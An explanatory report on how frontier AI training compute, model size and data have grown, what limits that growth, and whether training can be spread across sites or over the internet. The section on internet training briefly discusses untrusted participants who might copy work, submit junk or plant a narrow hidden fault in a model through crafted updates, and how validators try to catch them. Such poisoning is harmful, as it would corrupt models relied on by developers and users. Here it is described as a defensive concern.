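# Growth in AI training compute, model size and data, and what it means for decentralised training

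## What is a training run, and what would it mean to decentralise one?

A large language model is a program that predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the long calculation that sets these numbers. Developers measure its size in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The FLOP used to train the largest models has recently grown about fivefold a year, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI.

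Nearly all of this work happens in data centres, where one company controls thousands of identical chips connected by purpose-built networks. Decentralised training would spread the work over machines in many places. In the most ambitious version, the machines have many owners and communicate only over the public internet. Whether that can work depends largely on how much data the machines must send one another and how often. Both follow from how a single training step works.

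### One training step

A large training run repeats one short procedure around a million times. Each repetition starts with a batch, which is a sample of the training text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Meta's Llama 3 405B is a useful example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its size, data, hardware and speed. Each batch in that model's training run held about 16 million tokens.

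In the forward pass, the chips run the batch through the model's 126 layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its own parameters and passes the result up. For every position in the text, the model then outputs a probability for each token that might come next. The error, or loss, for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next in the text. The loss is 0.69 if p is one half and 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. Averaging the losses over the batch gives a single number.

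The backward pass works out how to lower that number. It runs from the top layer to the bottom, using the chain rule of calculus, and yields one slope per parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. The full list of slopes is the gradient. It has as many entries as the model has parameters, 405 billion here, and that is the source of most of the trouble with slow networks. The update then moves every parameter a small distance against its slope:

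θ ← θ − ηg

θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for the size of the move. Developers mostly use a refinement such as Adam, which also keeps running averages of past gradients. The next batch is processed with the new parameters, so in the standard procedure step 500 cannot start until step 499 has finished, however much hardware is available.

Pretraining applies this procedure to trillions of tokens of general text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

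### Counting the arithmetic

Two numbers fix the size of a pretraining run to a good approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used this count in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and it has become standard.

The 6 is bookkeeping. In the forward pass each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the product joins a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter per token. The backward pass takes four, for a reason that How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* sets out. Write a layer as Y = XW, with inputs X and parameters W. The backward pass needs the slope of the loss L with respect to W, in order to update the layer. It also needs the slope with respect to X, in order to carry the error down to the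 layer below:

∂L/∂W = Xᵀ(∂L/∂Y)

∂L/∂X = (∂L/∂Y)Wᵀ

Each of these is a matrix product as large as the original one, so each costs another two operations per parameter per token.

The rule leaves out attention, the part of the calculation that compares the tokens of a passage with one another. Attention adds roughly T/(8D′) as much computation as everything else, where T is the length of the passage in tokens and D′ is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token). For Llama 3 405B, with passages of 8,192 tokens and a width of 16,384, that is about 6 per cent. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), ignores attention for the same reason, putting it at under 10 per cent for the models of the time.

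With N at 405 billion and D at 15.6 trillion, the rule gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meta reports the same figure, but this proves little because Meta very probably used the same rule. Chip-hours are a rougher but more independent check. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey with later additions, lists 30.84 million chip-hours for this model, and Meta's chips sustained about 400 trillion FLOP per second each. Multiplying the two gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 17 per cent above Meta's figure. Stoppages would explain at least some of the gap.

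The formula needs a correction for mixture-of-experts models. These replace a large block in each layer with many smaller blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Most parameters are therefore unused for any given token, so N has to count only the active parameters, a convention that *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, also follows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active per token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). By the formula, its training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total, although it has more parameters. Only the arithmetic is reduced, since all 671 billion parameters still have to be held in memory somewhere, where they take up about 1,250 gigabytes according to *Memory Analysis on the Training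 Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025).

### Why thousands of chips must share the work

Training runs use many chips partly to save time. Meta trained on NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip. A single H100 running at 400 trillion FLOP per second would need about 3,000 years to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used up to 16,384 of them, and that many running at the same speed without interruption would need 67 days.

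Training a large model also takes more memory than one chip has. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3 405B occupies 810 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80. The parameters alone need eleven chips, and the gradient and Adam's running averages need several times as much space again. So developers have to divide the model as well as the data.

Data parallelism divides the data. Several replicas, each a full copy of the model, process different parts of the batch. They then average their gradients and all apply the same update:

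g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M)/M

If M replicas each process an equal share of the batch, the average of their gradients is exactly the gradient that a single machine would have computed on the whole batch, so splitting the work does not reduce the model's quality. But every replica has to exchange a number for every parameter at every step.

Pipeline parallelism splits the model's layers into consecutive stages, each held by a different group of chips. Each stage sends its intermediate results to the next stage in the forward pass and receives gradients from it in the backward pass. To keep later stages from sitting idle while earlier ones work, the software splits the batch into small pieces and feeds them in one after another. The amount of data sent between stages depends on the number of tokens and the width of the model, and no stage needs all the parameters.

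Meta combined the two with a third method, tensor parallelism, which splits the matrices inside a single layer and requires chips to exchange data so often that it normally stays within one server. The main phase at full scale used 128 replicas, each with 16 pipeline stages. Each stage had 8 chips sharing the same layers, for a total of 16,384 chips (128 × 16 × 8). By the rule above, one step on that many chips takes about six seconds. Other developers combine methods differently; the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), for example, describes a run on 2,048 chips with 16 pipeline stages, experts spread over 64 chips and no tensor parallelism.

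### One cluster, several sites, or the internet

Llama 3 405B was trained in the usual way, by one owner on one cluster in one place. People often use the word "decentralised" for two different ways of departing from this.

In multi-site training, one company trains a single model across several of its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and that NVIDIA has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Each site computes a gradient on its share of the batch, and the sites then average these gradients, which is data parallelism over longer distances. The company owns every machine and can pay for the cables it needs to connect the sites.

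In internet training, the machines belong to different people and the public internet connects them. A participant, or node, may be anything from one consumer graphics card to a server with eight data-centre chips. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run whose 330 contributed nodes were mostly consumer cards. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that trained a model of 72 billion parameters and was open to anyone with at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips.

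Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, complain that policy discussion conflates the two cases. They propose "distributed" for one company with many sites and "decentralised" for runs on contributed hardware with no central coordinator. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) draws much the same distinction but calls the two sides organisational and community-driven. Ownership seems a better test than coordination, since no system has yet done without central control altogether, as Kryś and colleagues concede. Among the open runs, Agora has a gatekeeper program that admits new nodes, and Covenant-72B has a validator that decides whose work counts. Some cases fall in between, such as a group of universities pooling machines that they each own. Still, success with multi-site training is weak evidence that internet training can succeed,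 mostly because the network links differ.

### How fast the links are

One way to compare links is by how long each would take to transfer 810 gigabytes, the size of one copy of Llama 3 405B's parameters. Network speeds are usually given in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits. The figure for chips inside one server comes from *Leveraging high-speed, rack-scale GPU interconnect with NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a guide to the hardware from the cloud company Nebius.

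| Link | Speed | Time for 810 GB | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip to chip inside an H100 server | 900 gigabytes/s per chip, both directions together | under 2 seconds | Nebius |
| Server to server in one cluster | 400 gigabits/s per chip | 16 seconds | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Dedicated fibre between sites (a design, not yet built) | 6 million gigabits/s per link | about 1 millisecond | Epoch AI |
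| Enterprise internet connection | 10 gigabits/s | 11 minutes | Epoch AI |
| Covenant-72B node, upload limit | 110 megabits/s | 16 hours | Lidin and colleagues |
| Typical home upload | 60 megabits/s | 30 hours | Epoch AI |

All the chips at a site share the link in the fibre row. Epoch AI's design joins 23 sites with some 3.7 million chips between them, or about 160,000 per site, which leaves each chip roughly 37 gigabits per second. That is a tenth of what Meta's chips had inside their cluster and about 600 times a home upload speed. Each site's link would have thirty times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, though Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost less than 1 per cent as much as building the data centres.

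Dong and colleagues put wide-area networks at 10 to 100 times slower than the connections inside a cluster. That holds for the best links between institutions, but the gap is much larger for a volunteer at home, whose upload is more than 6,000 times slower than Meta's server-to-server links. A home connection could send 45 megabytes in the six seconds of one Llama step. The fastest connections are also still improving. NVIDIA gives a speed of 1.8 terabytes per second per chip for its newer NVLink connections, which join 72 chips, up from eight in the H100 generation.

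Delay matters separately from capacity. Light takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometre through fibre, so Epoch AI's 4,800-kilometre network would add about 24 milliseconds to each exchange, and spending more on the network would not reduce this. The delay was at most tens of microseconds within Meta's cluster, but it can reach 200 milliseconds between the United States and Australia.

### What internet training adds

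Plain data parallelism is far too slow over home connections. Epoch AI estimates that exchanging one gradient for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days at upload speeds of 60 megabits per second. The run needs roughly 235,000 updates, so training would take around 5,000 years. Real projects therefore compress what they send, or send it far less often, and accept some loss of quality.

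The machines also differ in speed and memory. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one site with two old 32-gigabyte V100 chips, another with a single 24-gigabyte gaming card, and a third with a bank of much faster A100s. If all the sites must finish before the gradients can be averaged, the faster ones have to wait for the slowest. Mixing number formats between generations of chip can corrupt the average without any visible error. Institutional firewalls also often block incoming connections, which can prevent two nodes from connecting directly.

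Machines can also leave during a decentralised run. Hardware fails in data centres too, and the Llama 3 405B run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. But Meta owned spare hardware and could restart from a saved copy on the same known set of machines. In the 40 days of the Agora run, nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. Standard training software fixes its list of participants at the start and aborts when one leaves, so Avraham and colleagues had to build a system that routes work around missing nodes while training continues.

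Epoch AI regards bandwidth as the serious obstacle and expects neither unreliable hardware nor problems of trust to stop training at scale. The Agora run supports this view on hardware, at least for a model of 8.6 billion parameters. Trust is harder to judge. A participant in an open run may send junk to collect a reward, copy someone else's work, or try to damage the model. In Covenant-72B, the validator measures the loss on a small sample of text before and after applying a node's contribution. It marks the node down if the contribution helps more on random text than on the text assigned to that node, which is a sign of copying. It also rescales contributions so that no single large one can dominate the average. An average of 24.4 nodes submitted work in each round and 16.9 had it accepted, partly because the run capped the number accepted at 20.

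Checks of this kind should catch participants who skip work or make careless errors, but it is less clear whether they would catch an update designed to plant a narrow fault in the model without changing its average loss. INTELLECT-1, an earlier training run over the internet, avoided this problem by admitting only approved participants, which left it with a smaller pool of machines.

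## How fast is training compute growing?

Epoch AI maintains a public database of more than 3,700 AI models and estimates their training compute where it can. It finds that training compute for notable models of all kinds has grown 4.4x a year since 2010. For the largest language models, training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the total increase at about 10,000-fold.

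Epoch gets these rates by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of training compute:

log₁₀ C = a + bt

Here t is the release date in years. Compute grows by a factor of 10ᵇ each year, so growth of 5x a year means a slope b of about 0.7 and a doubling time of 12 × ln 2 / ln 5 ≈ 5.2 months.

A notable model is one that set a record on a recognised benchmark, drew over 1,000 citations, had many users or mattered historically. Usable estimates of training compute exist for 428 such models since 2010. The headline growth rate is 4.4x a year, but the regression published beside it gives 4.7x, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. Individual models vary widely around the trend. In 2023 alone, training compute ranged from 4.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for PeptideBERT, a protein model, to about a billion times more for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

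The language-model trend uses only models that ranked among the five largest by training compute when they came out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* fits a line to 42 of these models and finds that compute grew 4.8x a year (4.1x to 5.6x). The line accounts for 91 per cent of the variation, compared with 60 per cent for notable models. A later Epoch AI summary gives 5x a year (4x to 6x).

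### Estimating what companies do not publish

When a developer discloses the size of its model and dataset, the 6ND rule settles the matter. Otherwise Epoch looks for hardware details. Epoch AI's *Estimation* works through the case of ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020 that took about 2,500 days of running time on V100 chips. A V100 can perform at most 125 trillion FLOP per second, and Epoch assumes that the run achieved 30 per cent of that:

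2,500 days × 86,400 s/day × (1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The 30 per cent is an assumption, but large runs usually achieve 30 to 50 per cent, so it cannot be far out.

When a company discloses neither the model nor the hardware, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to score on each benchmark, using models with known compute, then uses the curves to estimate the undisclosed model's compute from its scores. Epoch tested the method by withholding the known compute of some models and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Llama 3 405B was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times too high. The method also tends to overestimate compute for newer models, because improved training techniques let them reach the same score with less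 compute. For that reason, Epoch chose not to use it on Gemini 2.0 Pro.

Epoch labels its compute estimates "confident" if they might be off by a factor of 3, "likely" if by a factor of 10 and "speculative" if by a factor of about 30. It gives GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as an example of a speculative estimate, because the figure relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run. Epoch's tables are also sometimes inconsistent, with one listing GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another at 2.1 × 10²⁶.

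Errors of this size matter much less for the trend than for any single model. If every recent estimate were three times too high, training compute would have grown about 3,300-fold since 2020 instead of 10,000-fold, or roughly 4.1x a year instead of 5x.

### How the choice of models changes the slope

The sample and the starting year have a larger effect. In May 2024 Epoch AI fitted the same database in several ways:

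| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x–4.6x |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x–5.7x |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x–4.9x |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x | 2.8x–4.1x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x–12.2x |
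| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x–7.3x |

The two AlphaGo systems, Go-playing programs from 2017, used most of their compute to generate practice games. They used so much more compute than other systems at the time that including them steepens the trend before 2018 and flattens it afterwards. Leaving them out is defensible, but including these two systems, out of hundreds, lowers the recent growth rate from 4.2x to 3.3x.

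The 9.5x figure has a simpler explanation. Language models in 2017 were small compared with other AI models, and developers caught up by using as much compute as others were already using for games and images. By about the time of GPT-3, in 2020, the largest language models were the largest models of any kind, and their growth fell to 5x. Epoch suggests, though not confidently, that the frontier as a whole also grew faster before 2018 because researchers could still scale up quickly on hardware they already had, and that growth slowed once training runs passed about 10²² FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters.

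A more direct check is to project forward from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP. At 4x a year, training compute would have reached 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the release of GPT-4 and 4 × 10²⁵ by that of Gemini 1.0 Ultra. At 5x, it would have reached 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. Epoch's estimates for the two models, 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, fall between these projections, so "4x to 5x" a year seems a fair summary of growth at the frontier. The gap between the two rates compounds, though. Over five years, compute grows about 1,000-fold at 4x a year and about 3,100-fold at 5x.

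### Where the growth comes from

Training compute is the number of chips, times the speed each one sustains, times the length of the run. Run length is the easiest factor to isolate. Frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020, with an interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. For 19 models with known training durations, Epoch also calculated how much compute the same hardware would have supplied in exactly one year. That amount grew 3.2x a year, while actual training compute grew 4.8x. Epoch attributes about a third of the growth to longer runs. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, Epoch's growth rates imply a share closer to a quarter.

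The rest comes from more and better chips. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* identifies the number of chips as probably the most important driver since 2018. Each year, the power needed for a frontier run has doubled while the power draw of a single chip has risen by only a few per cent, so the number of chips must have nearly doubled too. The remaining growth, very roughly 1.7x a year, comes from higher speed per chip. Part of this gain comes from developers moving to number formats with fewer digits, since Epoch counts an operation on short numbers the same as one on long numbers.

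Growth in training compute can also be split into growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar. The cost of a frontier training run is rising 3.5x a year, and since 2023 the performance each dollar buys in AI chips has risen 1.49x a year. Together these imply that compute grows 5.2x a year, close to the observed rate, with spending accounting for about 76% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The close match is somewhat lucky. In September 2025 Epoch still put cost growth at 2.4x a year, and performance per dollar has improved unevenly. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips came to make up most new purchases. Epoch estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, cost around $500 million. If costs grew 3.5x a year for three more years, a run of the same rank would cost about $21 billion.

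Data centres have grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI measures them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Colossus 1 in Memphis had the capacity of about 100,000 H100s when xAI opened it in 2024. In November 2026 the largest known site was Colossus 2, also in Memphis, with the capacity of 1.5 million. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest known site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. However, the trend is based on ten data points, and simulating errors in them gives growth rates from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found somewhat slower growth for the leading clusters of earlier years, with a doubling every nine months.

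If Colossus 2 sustained 400 trillion FLOP per second for each H100-equivalent, as Meta's chips did, it could repeat the whole Llama 3 405B run in under 18 hours and perform 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. But a large data centre may run many jobs at once, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, shares this one with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

### The largest run so far

Grok 4, released in July 2025, still had the largest known training run in Epoch's mid-2026 summary, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 13 times the training compute of Llama 3 405B and about 1,600 times that of GPT-3. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest known run grew 4.2x a year, slightly slower than the trend for the top five models.

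Some model has very probably used more training compute than Grok 4 since its release. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. But the leading companies have mostly stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate training compute, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models is limited after early 2025. The 5x trend is therefore well supported until about early 2025 and closer to an extrapolation after that.

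*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), by the commentator Vladimir Nesov, gives a higher estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest pretraining run of 2026, which he thinks probably produced Anthropic's Mythos 5. He infers this from the hardware companies are likely to have had, and Anthropic has not confirmed it. If the record had grown 5x a year from Grok 4, it would have reached that level around February 2026, so even if Nesov is right, the frontier is at best keeping to the trend.

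### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue this trend. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier.

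Epoch's explanation concerns post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning. Developers used to spend about 100 times more on pretraining than on post-training. Around September 2024 they found ways to make post-training much more productive, and Epoch estimates that a developer using them can cut pretraining about tenfold and reach the same performance. In Epoch's example, a model that once took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now takes $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could have applied the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Anthropic was beating it at coding, and it didn't have time to run the extra experiments and prepare the extra training problems that a model of that size would have needed.

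The figure of 5x a year describes the models that used the most compute, which need not be the best ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, whereas growth of 5x a year would have meant a factor of 56. The figure also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even as its flagship model shrank.

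Epoch expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, companies were raising post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would soon no longer be a small part of the total, and further gains would require larger training runs overall. Epoch therefore predicted, before GPT-6 existed, that it would take more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. The argument is sound if developers can find enough good training problems to use the compute on, which Epoch lists as an uncertainty.

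### Can growth of 5x a year last?

Longer runs will run out as a source of growth. A developer who waits before starting can use better chips and better methods, and at some point waiting beats training. Suppose the model must be ready at time T, the run starts at time s, and progress multiplies the value of each day's compute by eᵍ per year. If the hardware and methods are fixed at the start, the useful compute is

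E(s) = (T − s) × e^(gs),

which is largest when T − s = 1/g. Epoch AI takes methods to be improving 3x a year and chips 1.35x a year per dollar. Then g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4, and the longest sensible run is about 0.72 years, or 8.6 months. Frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, give or take two years. Developers can add chips or change methods partway through, so the limit is a soft one. Allowing runs of a full year moves the date to about March 2029. Either way growth then falls from 4.8x a year to something like 3.2x, unless companies add hardware faster.

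Adding hardware faster is hard because the world's supply is growing more slowly than training runs are. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees some sign of further slowing, though it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips. The total installed computing power still tripled in 2025, but if sales keep growing 2.5x a year, its growth will eventually slow to that rate.

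Training compute has grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute partly because the leading companies are taking a larger share of that supply. OpenAI has quadrupled its capacity each year while the world's has tripled, so its share has grown 1.33x a year. Multiplying 3x from world supply, 1.33x from a larger share and 1.4x from longer runs gives 5.6x a year, which is more than enough to explain the trend. Growth from a larger share is limited, however, because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their combined share keeps growing by a third each year, it will reach about 80 per cent within five years, and before then they will be competing with Google, Meta and xAI for the rest.

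Companies could also give more of their own chips to the final run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went on experiments, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* suggests that reallocation could sustain 5x annual growth for another one or two years. Reallocation is a one-time gain, and it takes chips away from the experiments that improve training methods. Raising the final run's share from a tenth of the fleet to half provides only one year of 5x growth.

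The remaining option is to build more, and spending has risen faster than Epoch expected. In 2025, when Epoch wrote about lead times, OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2x a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* now puts the rate at 3x for OpenAI and 4x for Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. This growth will be hard to sustain because worldwide capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. Once the leading companies have taken up most of the supply, growing their capacity 4x a year would require more than doubling that spending every year. Epoch thinks this is possible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

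A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. At 5x growth a year, training runs become 29 times larger in 2.1 years, so a company has to commit to a site long before it can see whether models a tenth as large will pay for themselves. Epoch estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes six months, for example, while building a new chip factory takes four or five years. A constant delay would not slow growth, because companies could order earlier, but Epoch estimates that these lengthening delays push the first trillion-dollar cluster from 2030 to 2035. xAI finished Colossus 1 in 122 days, but that site drew about 300 megawatts, and nobody has built a gigawatt-scale site so quickly.

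Nesov expects growth to slow. He projects a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031, which implies growth of about 3.9x a year from 2026 to 2028 and 2.2x a year after that. *Trends in AI* considers current trends likely to continue through 2030, but this seems unlikely for training compute, given the limits on run length and market share. Growth near 5x a year for another year or two, followed by 2.5x to 3x a year, fits the evidence better.

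Developers can also make a training run larger by spreading it across several sites. Epoch notes that OpenAI used multiple clusters for GPT-4.5, as Google did for Gemini 2.5. This lets developers exceed the capacity of any one building without waiting for a bigger one. Epoch expected no site much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. Using several sites doesn't increase the world's supply of chips, and it makes moving data harder, which is already a constraint inside a single cluster. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, a three-month run cannot efficiently exceed about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the chips would spend more time moving numbers than calculating with them. If compute grows 5x a year from Grok 4, the largest runs would reach that size in late 2027.

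## Why does scaling up work, and how should compute be split?

A language model's loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute. A scaling law is a formula fitted to this pattern. Developers fit the formula to the losses of many small models, then use it to predict the loss of a far larger model before paying to train it. The formula also helps them decide how to split compute between model size and data, since C ≈ 6ND means the same compute can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many.

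### The first laws favoured large models

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, working at OpenAI, measured the loss of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two were not holding the model back:

L ∝ N^(−0.076)

L ∝ D^(−0.095)

L ∝ C^(−0.050)

Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5 per cent, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. The shape of the network barely mattered, since a 40-fold change in the ratio of width to depth changed the loss by only a few per cent.

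Kaplan and colleagues also found that larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. They advised developers to train very large models and stop training well before the loss levelled off, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice: GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG had between 175 billion and 530 billion parameters, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

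### Chinchilla and the equal split

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer. Their team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways. First they trained each size of model for four different lengths and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Then they fixed nine compute budgets, tried many sizes within each, and used a parabola to locate the best one. Finally they fitted a single formula to all the results:

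L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. Together, the second and third terms are the reducible loss, which scaling can shrink.

To find the best split, replace D with C/(6N):

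L(N) = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

Raising N shrinks the second term and enlarges the third. The loss is lowest where its slope with respect to N is zero, which gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At that point, adding 1 per cent to the parameters lowers the loss by as much as adding 1 per cent to the tokens, so moving compute from one to the other gains nothing. Combining this condition with C = 6ND gives

N = G(C/6)^a and D = (1/G)(C/6)^b,

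with a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). Putting these back into the formula shows that the reducible loss falls as C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a and b are both one half, and parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate.

The three methods gave values of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for a, far below Kaplan's 0.73. To test the result, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, which had four times as many parameters. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher.

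### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the difference from Kaplan's results came from the learning-rate schedule, which sets how updates shrink during a training run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length. In later experiments, researchers found that the schedule explained little of the difference and identified other causes.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, point to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers. These are a negligible share of a large model but can be half of a small one. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models of the sizes Kaplan's team had trained, left out the embeddings, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78.

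In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's method and then corrected it one step at a time, using over 900 training runs. On one dataset the exponent began at 0.84. It fell to 0.71 when they counted the compute used by the model's last layer, and to 0.60 when they shortened the warm-up, an opening phase in which updates start small and grow. Matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the batch size and other settings for each model size brought it to 0.50, even without decaying the learning rate.

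The two papers differ on how much the counting error mattered, but their explanations are compatible. Both mistakes distorted the results more for small models than for large ones. The counting error made the smallest models look smaller than they were, and the warm-up required them to train on extra tokens. As a result, the best model size appeared to rise more steeply with compute than it does.

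### Correcting the Chinchilla formula

Chinchilla's third method had an error of its own. Its constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the other two methods implied about 20, the ratio the team actually used. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a study from Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of points in a published chart. Fitting the formula again gave

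L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The Chinchilla paper published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. One of its lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit even worse. The early stop also explained the paper's very narrow confidence intervals, which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify.

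The corrected formula gives a = 0.51 (standard error 0.02) and a best ratio of around 20 tokens per parameter, so all three methods now agree. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis against various perturbations and also found its advice robust.

### What five times the compute buys

The re-fitted constants give a = 0.513, b = 0.487, G = 0.12 and γ = 0.178. Starting from Chinchilla's compute, the best choices are as follows:

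| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 5 times as much | 165 billion | 2.9 trillion | 0.118 | 1.935 |
| 100 times as much | 766 billion | 12.5 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |

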